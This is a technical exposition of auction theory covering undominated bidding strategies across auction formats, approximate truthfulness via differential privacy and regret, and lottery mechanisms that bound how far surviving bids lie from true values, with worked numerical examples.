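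There is a limit to how low she can sensibly go. The best that the lower slot can ever offer is 80 free clicks, worth 64. The top slot earns at least that much if its price is no more than 0.16, since $100 \times (0.8 - 0.16) = 64$. So an advertiser who bids less than 0.16 can raise her bid to 0.16 without ever doing worse. If the higher bid moves her from the lower slot to the top one, she gains or breaks even. If it moves her from no slot to some slot, she gains. Writing $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the clicks in the two slots, the lowest surviving bid is

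$$v\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}\right).$$

All the bids from 0.16 to 0.8 survive. A bid of 0.5, for example, survives because she might think two situations equally likely. In one, both rivals bid the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 0.5, and she wants to outbid them. In the other, one rival bids 0 and the other bids somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, and she would rather take the lower slot for free than pay for the top one. Bidding less than 0.5 risks winning nothing in the first situation, and bidding more risks having to pay for the top slot in the second. The truthful bid survives because her rivals might both bid the same amount, anywhere between 0 and 1. She then gets either the top slot at that price or nothing, as in a second-price auction.

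With only one rival for the two slots, the lower slot is always free, so the top slot is better only if it costs less than 0.16 per click. A bid of 0.16 therefore dominates every other bid, including the truthful one. With more than two slots and enough rivals, the lower limit depends on the smallest proportional drop in clicks from one slot to the next. If two neighbouring slots get the same number of clicks, the limit is zero.

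### Uniform-price auctions for several units

Governments sell treasury notes and emissions permits in uniform-price auctions, where every winner pays the same price per unit. *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (Markakis and Telelis, 2012) analyses the version in which that price is the highest losing bid. Bidders submit a separate bid for each unit, in decreasing order, and each extra unit is worth no more to them than the one before.

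Suppose a bidder in a two-unit auction values the first unit at 0.8 and the second at 0.5. Her bid for the first unit works like a bid in a second-price auction. It never sets the price she pays, because it can be the highest losing bid only if she wins nothing. Markakis and Telelis prove that in every undominated strategy she bids her true value for the first unit.

Her bid for the second unit can set the price she pays for the first. Suppose a single rival wants one unit and bids 0.4. If she bids her values, 0.8 and 0.5, she wins both units at 0.4 each and earns $1.3 - 0.8 = 0.5$. If she lowers her second bid to 0, she and the rival win one unit each, the highest losing bid is 0, and she earns 0.8. But if the rival wants both units and bids 0.4 for each, she still earns 0.5 with the truthful second bid and only 0.4 with a second bid of 0.

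So her second bid can be anything from 0 to 0.5. A bid of 0.3, for example, is best if she mostly expects the two highest rival bids to be equal and below 0.3, but sees a small chance that one will be unbeatable and the other 0, in which case her second bid sets the price. A second bid above 0.5 does not survive, because it can only win the second unit for more than it is worth or raise the price of the first.

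Economists call this shading *demand reduction*, and it can be drastic. In an example from Markakis and Telelis, one bidder values each of three units at 1, and two rivals each want one unit, which they value at 2/3 and 1/2. In one equilibrium, the first bidder bids 1 for one unit and 0 for the other two. She gets one unit for free and earns 1. Winning all three would also earn her 1, because she would pay 2/3 for each, so she has no reason to bid more.

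The multi-unit Vickrey auction avoids the problem because the price of each unit depends only on rival bids. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* shows that the comparison between neighbouring bids again depends on one case for each unit, and that only truthful bids are undominated.

### Simultaneous second-price auctions

A seller with several different items can run a separate second-price auction for each at the same time. Bidders have to make one bid per item, even though an item's worth may depend on what else they win. Markakis and Telelis note that researchers who study such formats often assume that no bidder's bids on a set of items add up to more than the set is worth to her. The usual justification is that such overbids may be dominated, but whether they are depends on how winning one item affects the value of the others.

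Suppose a bidder wants a holiday flat for one week. Two flats are for sale, each worth 0.8 to her, and a second flat adds nothing. Bidding 0.9 on one flat instead of 0.8 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is around 0.8 to 0.9, and she can then pay more than 0.8 for the flat. The flat adds at most 0.8 to whatever else she wins, so bidding 0.8 dominates bidding 0.9. If an item never adds more to a collection than it is worth alone, the same argument rules out every bid above the item's own value.

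But she may bid 0.8 on *both* flats, a total of 1.6 for a pair worth 0.8. Suppose she is sure that a rival will make one flat unaffordable but doesn't know which. She is then in a second-price auction for the other flat, and bidding 0.8 on each is her unique best choice, so this pair of bids survives. She would still lose 0.6 if the highest rival bid on each flat were 0.7. Avoiding dominated bids therefore justifies a limit on each bid, but not the limit on totals.

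When items are worth more together, even the limit on separate bids fails. Suppose two adjoining plots of land are worth 0.8 as a pair and nothing separately. A bidder who expects both plots to sell at the same price, anywhere between 0 and 1, wants the pair if each plot costs less than 0.4. Her unique best choice is to bid 0.4 on each plot, which is more than either is worth alone, and she risks winning just one if the prices turn out to differ.

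### Bidders who maximise value instead of profit

So far, every bidder has maximised profit. Many online advertisers instead use bidding software to win as much value as possible while keeping total spending at or below the total value won. Researchers call such an advertiser a *value maximiser* with a return-on-spend limit. An advertiser who wants a higher return also fits this description if her values are scaled down.

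Balseiro, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World*, adapted weak dominance to this goal. They count breaking the limit as worse than any outcome that respects it, and rank the outcomes that respect it by value won. For advertising slots sold by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, they prove that the dominated bids are now those below the value of a click. Raising such a bid to that value either changes nothing or wins extra clicks that cost no more than they are worth. Total value rises by at least as much as spending, so the limit still holds if it held before. The result applies wherever the advertiser's value is high enough to earn a slot under truthful bidding and the seller's minimum price is below that value.

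High bids survive because a bargain in one auction can offset an overpriced win in another. Suppose a value-maximising advertiser bids in two second-price auctions, each for an item worth 0.8 to her, and the highest rival bids are 0.3 and 0.9. If she bids truthfully, she wins only the first item. If she raises her second bid to 0.95, she wins both items, worth 1.6, for 1.2. This doubles the value she wins and keeps her within her limit, though a profit maximiser would regret the second purchase. But if the rival bids are 0.75 and 0.9, the same overbid brings her spending to 1.65 and breaks the limit. So in the second auction, neither the truthful bid nor the overbid dominates.

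Software commonly bids the same multiple of value in every auction. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) explains that under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules, a multiple of 1 always gives the highest profit but typically not the most value within the limit. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) excludes multiples below 1, and *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) does the same for second-price auctions under an explicit "undominated bids assumption".

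The assumption is weaker in the generalized second-price auction. Balseiro and colleagues show that if an advertiser must use one multiple everywhere, multiples below 1 are dominated. A multiple of 1 gets her slots that are at least as good and never breaks the limit, since no click costs more than her bid. But if she can choose each bid separately, they can rule out only bids below the seller's minimum price, because a higher bid can leave her worse off. In the earlier example of 100 and 80 clicks, moving from the lower slot at 0.1 per click to the top slot at 0.7 gains 20 clicks, worth 16, but raises spending from 8 to 70. She may have needed that money to win something better in another auction.

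In first-price auctions, the change of goal leaves only the truthful bid, which a profit maximiser should never make. A bidder who bids the same multiple of her value everywhere pays exactly that multiple of the value she wins. Any multiple above 1 breaks the limit as soon as she wins anything, and any multiple below 1 wins less than she could have within the limit. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) accordingly finds that the best multiple is exactly 1 for an advertiser with a target cost per sale or sign-up and no separate budget.

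Some value maximisers must respect their limit in each auction separately, so savings in one cannot offset losses in another. Fadaei and Bichler (2016), in *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders*, describe bidders who want the most valuable outcome they can get without paying more than it is worth. For a single item, such a bidder should bid her value, whether the winner pays her own bid or the second-highest bid.

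The bids that survive change again when several units are for sale. In *Learning Safe Strategies for Value Maximizing Buyers in Uniform Price Auctions*, Golrezaei and Sahoo (2024) study a uniform-price auction where the price is the lowest *winning* bid. They consider only *safe* bids, which ensure that a bidder never pays more in total than her units are worth, whatever her rivals bid. If the first unit is worth 0.8 to her and the second 0.5, she can safely bid up to 0.8 for one unit or up to 0.65 each for two, because two units are worth 0.65 on average. When she can make a separate bid for each unit, the only safe bids that survive are 0.8 for the first and 0.65 for the second. She can bid more than 0.5 for the second unit because her surplus on the first can cover the loss.

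Bidders often name only a few prices for large quantities, and more safe bids then survive. In the European Union's 2023 emissions auctions, bidders submitted about 4.35 price–quantity pairs on average. A bidder who can name only one price might offer 0.8 for one unit or 0.65 for each of two. If she faces two rival bids of 0.7, only the first offer wins anything, but if both are 0.6, the second offer wins more. Using only safe bids can also reduce the value a bidder wins. Golrezaei and Sahoo show that the best safe strategy wins at least half the value of the best fixed strategy in hindsight that uses the same number of pairs and stays within the limit in every round.

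The table collects the results for the examples above. "Truth" means bidding what each item, click or extra unit is worth to the bidder.

| Format and bidder's goal | Bids removed | Bids left | Is the truth left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, profit, value 0.8 | 0.8 and above, and 0 if a coin toss settles ties | Above 0 and below 0.8 | No |
| Generalized second-price, profit, value 0.8, slots with 100 and 80 clicks, two rivals | Below 0.16 and above 0.8 | 0.16 to 0.8 | Yes |
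| Uniform-price at the highest losing bid, profit, units worth 0.8 and 0.5 | First bids other than 0.8, second bids above 0.5 | 0.8 for the first unit, 0 to 0.5 for the second | Yes |
| Simultaneous second-price, profit, two flats worth 0.8 each or together | Above 0.8 on either flat | Include 0.8 on both flats | Yes |
| Simultaneous second-price, profit, two plots worth 0.8 only as a pair | Not every bid above a plot's separate value of 0 | Include 0.4 on each plot | Yes |
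| Several second-price auctions, most value within an overall limit | Below value | Value, and bids above it | Yes |
| Several first-price auctions, most value within an overall limit, one multiple everywhere | Every multiple except 1 | Value | Yes, and nothing else |
| Uniform-price at the lowest winning bid, most value within a limit per auction, safe bids only, units worth 0.8 and 0.5 | All other safe bids | 0.8 for the first unit, 0.65 for the second | No |

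## Why approximate truthfulness alone does not keep bids near the truth

Exactly truthful mechanisms are scarce, and most of the auctions in the previous section leave a wide range of bids. Many designers have therefore settled for mechanisms in which a lie gains very little. A set of lecture notes, *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), calls a mechanism approximately truthful if no agent can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the notation of the earlier sections,

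$$u(v, r) \ge u(b, r) - \varepsilon \text{ for every } b \text{ and } r.$$

The inequality limits how much a bidder can gain by misreporting, but not how far a surviving bid can lie from the bidder's value. That distance, $\eta = |b - v|$, can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, because a bid survives if it is uniquely best in a single case, even by only 0.0001.

### An almost truthful auction

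Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays $(1-\alpha)$ times the second-highest bid plus $\alpha$ times her own. With $\alpha = 0$ this is Vickrey's auction, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is a first-price auction. Let $\alpha$ be 0.001, let the bidder's value be 0.8, and let ties go to her. If the highest rival bid is $p$ and she wins with a bid of $b$, she earns

$$0.8 - 0.999p - 0.001b.$$

When $p$ is below 0.8, the truthful bid earns $0.999(0.8 - p)$. Her best bid is exactly $p$, which earns $0.8 - p$. The difference is $0.001(0.8 - p)$, which is at most 0.0008. When $p$ is above 0.8, winning costs more than the good is worth, so she cannot improve on the truthful bid, which loses and earns 0. The auction is therefore approximately truthful with $\varepsilon = 0.0008$.

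Only bids above 0.8 are dominated. A bid of 0.3, for example, is undominated. If the highest rival bid is also 0.3, this bid wins and earns 0.5, while any lower bid loses and any higher bid wins but pays slightly more. The same argument applies to every other bid below 0.8. The truthful bid of 0.8 is also undominated, because any lower bid sometimes loses a good that 0.8 would have won at a profit, and any higher bid can only raise her payment or win at a loss.

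| $\alpha$ | Most that a misreport can gain | Surviving bids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (second-price) | 0 | 0.8 only |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 1 (first-price) | 0.8 | 0 up to, but not including, 0.8 |

As $\alpha$ falls, the possible gain shrinks steadily, but the range of surviving bids stays wide until $\alpha$ reaches zero, where only a single bid survives. The tie rule has little effect on this range. If a coin toss settles ties, a bid of 0 no longer survives, but any positive bid up to 0.799 is still uniquely best for a bidder who expects the highest rival bid to be uniformly distributed between 0 and that bid.

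Few people would bid 0.1 in this auction. Compared with bidding truthfully, bidding 0.1 saves 0.0007 if the highest rival bid is 0.1 and gives up about 0.3 if it is 0.5. A bidder choosing between the two would prefer 0.1 only if she thought the first case more than 428 times as likely as the second. If she thinks the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, her best bid is about 0.7992. An analyst can therefore predict nearly truthful bids by assuming that bidders have broad beliefs about their rivals, but the analyst eliminated only dominated bids in the hope of avoiding assumptions about beliefs.

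### Limiting the influence of each report

A general method for building approximately truthful mechanisms comes from research on privacy. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let $M(t)(s)$ be the probability that a mechanism chooses alternative $s$ when the agents' reports are $t$. The mechanism is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of reports $t$ and $t'$ that differ in one agent's report,

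$$M(t)(s) \le e^{\varepsilon} M(t')(s) \text{ for every } s.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, one agent can raise the probability of an outcome from 0.5 to at most about 0.505. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar (2007) observed that agents with so little influence have little incentive to lie.

Their *exponential mechanism* achieves this privacy while favouring good outcomes. The designer scores each alternative with a function $F(t, s)$ between 0 and 1, such as the average revenue from charging a price $s$. With $n$ agents, suppose that changing one report moves any score by at most $d/n$. The mechanism then picks $s$ at random, with probability proportional to

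$$e^{\,n\varepsilon F(t,s)/2d}.$$

Changing one report multiplies or divides each of these weights by at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The same is true of their sum, so no probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

It takes only a few lines to get from privacy to approximate truthfulness. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, give the proof. Let an agent's utility $u(s)$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $t$ and $t'$ differ only in her report. Then

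$$\sum_s M(t)(s)\,u(s) \le e^{\varepsilon} \sum_s M(t')(s)\,u(s).$$

The sum on the right is her expected utility under $t'$, which is at most 1. Switching from $t'$ to $t$ therefore gains her at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which is less than $2\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The same bound holds with $t$ and $t'$ exchanged, so no change of report can raise or lower her expected utility by as much as $2\varepsilon$.

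This proof applies to any two reports, whether or not either is truthful, so every report is approximately dominant, even one far from the truth. Nissim and colleagues object that honesty may then have no advantage over any other strategy. Honesty does have an advantage in the almost truthful auction, because a bidder who lies there can gain at most 0.0008 but can lose nearly 0.8.

They also object that McSherry and Talwar give no guidance on how to set $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ weakens the incentive to lie, but it makes the choice of outcome more random. If everyone is honest, the expected score falls short of the best possible score by at most

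$$\frac{4d}{n\varepsilon} \ln\left(\frac{n\varepsilon |S|}{2d}\right),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of alternatives. With 100,000 agents, two alternatives and $d = 1$, this limit is about 0.03 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about 0.18 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

### When a lie dominates the truth

Their third objection is that a misreport can dominate the truth. In their example, a monopolist sells a digital good that costs nothing to copy, at a price of either 0.5 or 1. Each buyer's value is slightly above one of these prices, say 0.6 or 1.1. The exponential mechanism chooses one price for everybody, using average revenue as the score, and each buyer then decides whether to buy.

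Every buyer prefers the lower price, and each report of 0.6 makes the lower price more likely. A buyer with value 1.1 therefore does better by reporting 0.6 than by reporting 1.1, whatever the others report. Truthful reporting is strictly dominated for her, so even the most cautious elimination rule removes it.

The seller can lose a lot even when each buyer who lies gains little. For example, suppose there are 1,000 buyers, all with value 1.1, and $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

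| | All report 1.1 | All report 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a price of 1 | $e^{10}$ | $e^{0}$ |
| Weight on a price of 0.5 | $e^{5}$ | $e^{5}$ |
| Probability of a price of 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Average revenue per buyer | 0.997 | 0.503 |

If the other 999 buyers are honest, the last buyer gains about 0.00003 by lying. Her report matters most when the two prices are almost equally likely, and even then she gains only about 0.00125. Yet if every buyer lies for this gain, the seller loses almost half of the revenue. In a later version of the paper, Nissim and colleagues (2012) add that Xiao has found a second example, about where to locate public facilities.

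Each buyer has her own reason to lie and does not need to coordinate with anyone. Resistance to coalitions, which McSherry and Talwar count among the advantages of differential privacy, therefore does not help here.

### Regret in auctions designed by machine learning

Researchers who design auctions by machine learning also measure truthfulness by the gain from lying. The best-known system is RegretNet, which Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*. One neural network turns bids into an allocation, and another turns them into payments. Training adjusts both to raise revenue while pushing each bidder's *expected regret* towards zero:

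$$\mathbf{E}\left[\max_{b}\, u(b, r) - u(v, r)\right].$$

The average here is over the bidders' possible values, and the rivals' bids $r$ equal their true values. If every combination of values is possible, zero regret for every bidder means the auction is exactly truthful.

Small positive regret is a weaker guarantee than approximate truthfulness because it limits only the average gain from misreporting. If a bidder can gain 0.5 in one case out of 10,000 and nothing otherwise, her expected regret is 0.00005. Low regret also doesn't keep bids close to values, since a bid far from the bidder's value may change her payoff very little. In the almost truthful auction, with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, expected regret is $\alpha/6$, or about 0.00017. Halving $\alpha$ reduces it to about 0.00008. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders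 via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), which uses RegretNet as a baseline, tolerates regret of up to 0.0001. An auction can meet that standard even though every bid from 0 to the bidder's value is undominated.

Dütting and colleagues defend regret as a "quantifiable relaxation" of exact truthfulness that makes hard design problems manageable. Economists know the revenue-maximising auction for a single item, but they have no general solution even for two bidders and two items. For two bidders and three items, with values rounded to five levels, a standard linear program took 69 hours, while RegretNet found an auction with lower regret in just over nine. Where economists know the best auction, RegretNet's learned allocation and payment rules closely match it.

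That match is good evidence that low regret can lead a designer to nearly optimal rules. It is weaker evidence about bidding, because the revenue figures are calculated as if everyone bids truthfully. The paper also proves that low regret in a large enough training sample carries over to new values from the same distribution, but this result also assumes that rivals bid truthfully.

Regret is hard to measure because the program has to find each bidder's best lie, usually by adjusting a trial misreport step by step. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026), a poorly configured search can systematically miss profitable lies and make an auction look more truthful than it is. Designers also choose how much regret to accept. In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), the training settings control the trade-off between regret and revenue. *Towards Prior-Free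 Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021) combines learned auctions with differential privacy, but both techniques work by limiting what bidders can gain from lying.

### Truthfulness in large markets

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) gives a more developed defence of approximate truthfulness. It considers a bidder who thinks her rivals' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report a positive chance. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for any such distribution and any $\varepsilon > 0$, no misreport gains her more than $\varepsilon$ on average once the market is big enough.

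Of two common ways to sell government bonds, the uniform-price auction meets this criterion and the pay-as-bid auction does not. In a uniform-price auction, a bidder gains from bidding below her value only if she can move the common price, which she almost never can in a large market. In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay their own bids, so she gains from bidding below her value however many rivals she has.

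Passing the test does not bring the surviving bids closer to the truth. In an example from Azevedo and Budish, there are two units for sale per bidder. One bidder wants two units and values each at \$150, while every rival asks for two units at \$100 each. The price is the highest one at which demand is at least equal to supply. If she bids honestly, she pays \$100 for each unit and earns \$50 per unit. If she asks for only one unit, demand falls short of supply at every price, and she gets it for free. She does even better by bidding \$1 for each of two units, because the price then falls to \$1 and she gets both. Only a report with a value of \$1 earns this much, so at least one such report survives elimination, however large the market.

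Azevedo and Budish consider this kind of manipulation unrealistic, because the bidder needs extremely detailed information about her rivals. Suppose she loses a little by searching for the best misreport, or by lying at all. In a large enough market, that loss exceeds the expected gain from lying, so she does best to report truthfully. They prove that the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any mechanism that treats agents alike and never makes one agent prefer another's outcome. The Wharton School uses similar reasoning in the training manual for its course-allocation system, telling students that each is only one of 1,600 and cannot influence prices.

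Some field evidence supports this view. Azevedo and Budish (2016), in an earlier version of the paper, cite studies of government securities auctions that found considerable shading in pay-as-bid auctions but negligible shading in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders. Bidders in these auctions seem to respond to the size of the possible gain, which eliminating dominated strategies ignores.

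The reply is less convincing for the monopolist's buyers. They do not need to study the market to find the best lie, since reporting the lower value is best whatever the others do. Only a dislike of lying would keep them honest, and because their reports hardly affect them, even a slight motive to lie would change their minds.

Azevedo and Budish recognise a related problem, which is that any voting rule that treats voters alike passes their test trivially, because everyone gets the same outcome and one ballot almost never matters in a large electorate. They therefore propose a stricter version, in which each agent must also strictly prefer the truth to at least one misreport under at least one distribution of rivals' reports, even in the limit of a large market. The uniform-price auction passes the stricter test because a bidder's own report still determines how many units she gets. The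 monopolist's mechanism fails it because everyone is offered the same price and one report has almost no effect on that price.

Even the stricter version requires only one misreport to hurt the agent, so it does not limit how far a surviving bid can be from the truth. To set such a limit, a mechanism must make the agent lose more from every distant misreport than she could gain from it. Nissim and colleagues do this by occasionally replacing the private mechanism with a truth-extraction lottery, in which lying causes a definite loss.

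## Calculating an interval of surviving bids around the true value

The monopolist in the previous section can stop her buyers from lying by adding a small lottery. With probability $q$, she ignores the reports and tosses a coin to choose a price of 0.5 or 1. Each buyer must then buy if her reported value is above the price, and cannot buy if it is below. Nissim and colleagues call this a "commitment mechanism", because it makes agents act on their reports.

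Suppose a buyer with value 1.1 reports 0.6. When the coin sets the price at 1, she misses a purchase that would gain her 0.1, so the lie costs her 0.05 on average in the lottery. In the main mechanism, the lie gains her at most about 0.00125. If the monopolist runs the lottery 3 per cent of the time, the lie costs her $0.03 \times 0.05 = 0.0015$ overall and gains her at most about 0.0012. A buyer with value 0.6 who reports 1.1 only makes the higher price more likely, and sometimes has to pay 1 for a good worth 0.6 to her. Truth therefore strictly dominates lying for both kinds of buyer.

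The lottery removes every lie here because, with only two possible reports, a bidder who lies loses at least a fixed amount. If values can be any number between 0 and 1, she can lie by 0.001 and lose almost nothing in the lottery. Some small lies may therefore survive, but the designer can calculate how small they must be.

### Weighing the gain against the penalty

Let a misreport lie at distance $\eta$ from the bidder's value. Suppose that, whatever the other bidders do, it gains her at most $G\eta$ in the main mechanism and costs her at least $c\eta^2/2$ in the lottery. Both $G$ and $c$ include the probability that the designer runs that part. The misreport then changes her expected payoff by at most

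$$G\eta - \frac{c\eta^2}{2},$$

which is negative whenever $\eta > 2G/c$. Truth earns strictly more than such a misreport against every combination of rival bids, so even strict elimination removes it. Every surviving bid lies within $2G/c$ of the bidder's value.

A simple lottery can impose a quadratic penalty on misreports. It picks one bidder at random and draws a price uniformly from 0 to 1. She gets the good at that price if her bid is at least as high, and otherwise nobody gets it. Suppose the chosen bidder's value is 0.8. If she bids 0.6, she misses a gain when the price falls between 0.6 and 0.8. This happens with probability 0.2, and the missed gain averages 0.1, so her expected loss is 0.02. If she bids 0.9, she overpays by 0.05 on average with probability 0.1, so her expected loss is 0.005. In general, a misreport of size $\eta$ changes the outcome with probability $\eta$, and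 her average loss is then $\eta/2$, so her expected loss is $\eta^2/2$.

With $n$ bidders, each one faces this lottery with probability $q/n$, so $c = q/n$. Bidders must bid before they learn whether the lottery will run. Otherwise they could bid truthfully in the lottery and lie in the main mechanism.

The main mechanism must also limit the gain from lying. Nissim and colleagues illustrate this with a seller whose $n$ buyers each value a good at either $1/n$ or slightly more than 1. The seller usually charges the price that maximises revenue given the reports, which is 1 if even one buyer reports the high value. If everyone else reports the low value, a high-value buyer who does the same pays $1/n$ instead of 1, a gain of almost 1 that a rare lottery cannot outweigh. Everyone reporting the low value is therefore an equilibrium, and with 100 buyers the seller may earn 0.01 per buyer instead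 of 1.

Approximate truthfulness limits the gain to a fixed amount, whatever the size of the lie. If that amount is $\varepsilon$, again including the probability of the main mechanism, truth dominates every bid further away than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{c}}.$$

This gives an interval for any approximately truthful mechanism to which the designer can add such a lottery, but the interval is often wide. Reducing $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 narrows it only by a factor of 10, whereas the same reduction in $G$ narrows the first interval by a factor of 100.

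### The strongest possible lottery

*Approaching Utopia* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues, 2018) shows that no other lottery can punish lies more severely than a uniformly random price across the whole range of values.

Consider a mechanism for a single bidder. If she reports $b$, she gets the good with probability $a(b)$ and pays $p(b)$ on average, so a bidder with value $v$ earns $v\,a(b) - p(b)$. Let $U(v)$ be what she earns by reporting her value truthfully. The mechanism is *c-strongly truthful* if every misreport costs at least a multiple of its squared distance from the truth:

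$$U(v) - \big[v\,a(b) - p(b)\big] \ge \frac{c}{2}(b - v)^2 \text{ for every } v \text{ and } b.$$

To see what this requires, fix a report $b$ and plot its payoff against the bidder's true value. The result is a straight line with slope $a(b)$ that meets the curve $U$ at $v = b$. In a truthful mechanism no such line rises above $U$, so $U$ is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and the line is its tangent at $b$. The cost of the lie is the vertical gap between the curve and this tangent:

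$$U(v) - U(b) - a(b)(v - b).$$

A function is *strongly convex* with constant $c$ if this gap is always at least $c(v-b)^2/2$. A mechanism is therefore $c$-strongly truthful exactly when $U$ is strongly convex with the same constant. The strongest lottery has the most sharply curved $U$ whose slope stays between 0 and 1, since the slope is a probability.

If values range from $L$ to $H$, the *linear mechanism* sets

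$$a(v) = \frac{v - L}{H - L}, \qquad U(v) = \frac{(v-L)^2}{2(H-L)}.$$

Offering a price drawn uniformly from $L$ to $H$ has this effect. The gap between $U$ and its tangent is $(v-b)^2/(2(H-L))$, so the mechanism is strongly truthful with $c = 1/(H-L)$.

To prove that no mechanism has a larger constant, apply the definition to the two most extreme lies. A bidder with value $H$ could report $L$, and a bidder with value $L$ could report $H$. For a $c$-strongly truthful mechanism, this gives

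$$U(H) - U(L) - a(L)(H-L) \ge \frac{c}{2}(H-L)^2,$$

$$U(L) - U(H) + a(H)(H-L) \ge \frac{c}{2}(H-L)^2.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves

$$\big[a(H) - a(L)\big](H-L) \ge c(H-L)^2.$$

The two probabilities differ by at most 1, so $c$ is at most $1/(H-L)$.

The penalty therefore weakens as the range of possible values grows. A lie of \$10 costs 50 cents in the lottery if values range from \$0 to \$100, but only 5 cents if they range up to \$1,000. Without an upper limit on values, no mechanism is strongly truthful for any positive $c$. For that case, Fiat and colleagues propose penalties based on the size of the lie relative to the value, but the share of her utility that a bidder loses still shrinks slowly as her value grows.

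### Adding the lottery to an almost truthful auction

In the almost truthful auction from the previous section, the winner pays $1-\alpha$ times the second-highest bid plus $\alpha$ times her own. With $\alpha = 0.001$, every bid from 0 to 0.8 survives for a bidder with value 0.8. Suppose the auctioneer now runs this auction with probability $1-q$ and the lottery with probability $q$.

Truth still dominates every bid above the bidder's value, because the lottery only adds to the cost of overbidding.

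A bid $\eta$ below her value saves her $\alpha\eta$ if she still wins the auction. If she loses a good that she would have won by bidding truthfully, she gives up a profit of at least zero and saves nothing. So $G = (1-q)\alpha$ and $c = q/n$, and every surviving bid satisfies

$$v - b \le \frac{2n(1-q)\alpha}{q}.$$

For two bidders, with $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the limit is 0.036, so a bidder with value 0.8 will bid between 0.764 and 0.8. The table shows how the lower end of this interval changes with $q$ and $\alpha$.

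| Lottery probability $q$ | $\alpha = 0.0001$ | $\alpha = 0.001$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.760 | 0.404 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.440 |
| 0.2 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.640 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, running the lottery 1 per cent of the time achieves nothing, because the calculated limit of 3.96 exceeds the whole range of values. The lottery also becomes less effective as the number of bidders rises, since each is less likely to face it. With ten bidders, $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.8. To narrow the two-bidder interval to 0.01 at $\alpha = 0.001$, the auctioneer would have to run the lottery about 29 per cent of the time, which would reduce welfare and revenue.

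Knowing that a small underbid saves only a small amount narrows the interval. A designer who knew only that no misreport gains this bidder more than 0.0008 would have to use the square-root formula. With $\varepsilon = 0.9 \times 0.0008 = 0.00072$ and $c = 0.05$, that formula limits her bid to within about 0.17 of her value.

The interval contains every surviving bid, but some of the bids inside it may not survive, because the method compares each bid only with the truth. Suppose the bidder with value 0.8 is certain to win the auction because her only rival bids 0. She then balances the saving in her payment against the lottery penalty, and her best bid is $n(1-q)\alpha/q = 0.018$ below her value, at 0.782. A bid of 0.782 also earns more than any lower bid whatever the rival does:

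- If both bids win the auction, the lottery penalty for bidding lower outweighs the saving in payment.
- If only 0.782 wins, it makes a profit in the auction and also does better in the lottery.
- If both lose, 0.782 does better in the lottery.

So 0.782 dominates the bids from 0.764 up to but not including 0.782, although a truthful bid does not. If ties go to the bidder, all the bids from 0.782 to 0.8 survive, because each is her unique best reply to a rival who bids the same amount. The calculated interval is therefore twice as wide as the set of surviving bids.

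### Bidders who care about each other's profits

Fiat and colleagues use the lottery to protect auctions from spite and altruism. In a second-price auction, suppose a bidder with value 0.3 knows that a rival with value 0.8 has bid truthfully. The first bidder will lose and pay nothing whether she bids 0.3 or 0.79, but bidding 0.79 cuts the rival's profit from 0.5 to 0.01. Even the slightest spite makes the higher bid worthwhile. An altruistic loser would bid less than her value to leave the winner with more.

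In the model, each bidder cares about her own profit plus a multiple of each rival's profit. The multiple is negative for spite and positive for altruism. Let $\gamma$ be the largest absolute value the multiple can take. If $\gamma = 0.001$, a bidder would give up at most a tenth of a cent to change a rival's profit by a dollar.

The auctioneer runs the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism with probability $1-q$ and the lottery otherwise. In the first of these, a misreport cannot raise the bidder's own profit, so she can gain only through her effect on her rivals. A rival's profit is the difference between two totals: the value of the chosen allocation, and the value that the others could have obtained without her. According to the paper, changing a bid by $\eta$ moves each total by at most $\eta$, so it moves each rival's profit by at most $2\eta$. With $n-1$ rivals, $G = 2(n-1)(1-q)\gamma$,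 and with $c = q/n$ the surviving bids satisfy

$$|b - v| \le \frac{4n(n-1)(1-q)\gamma}{q}.$$

The interval extends above and below the true value because spite raises bids and altruism lowers them. For two bidders, with $\gamma = 0.001$ and $q = 0.1$, a bid can differ from the value by at most 0.072, so a bidder with value 0.8 bids between 0.728 and 0.872. For ten bidders, the limit is 3.24, which is too large to rule out any bids.

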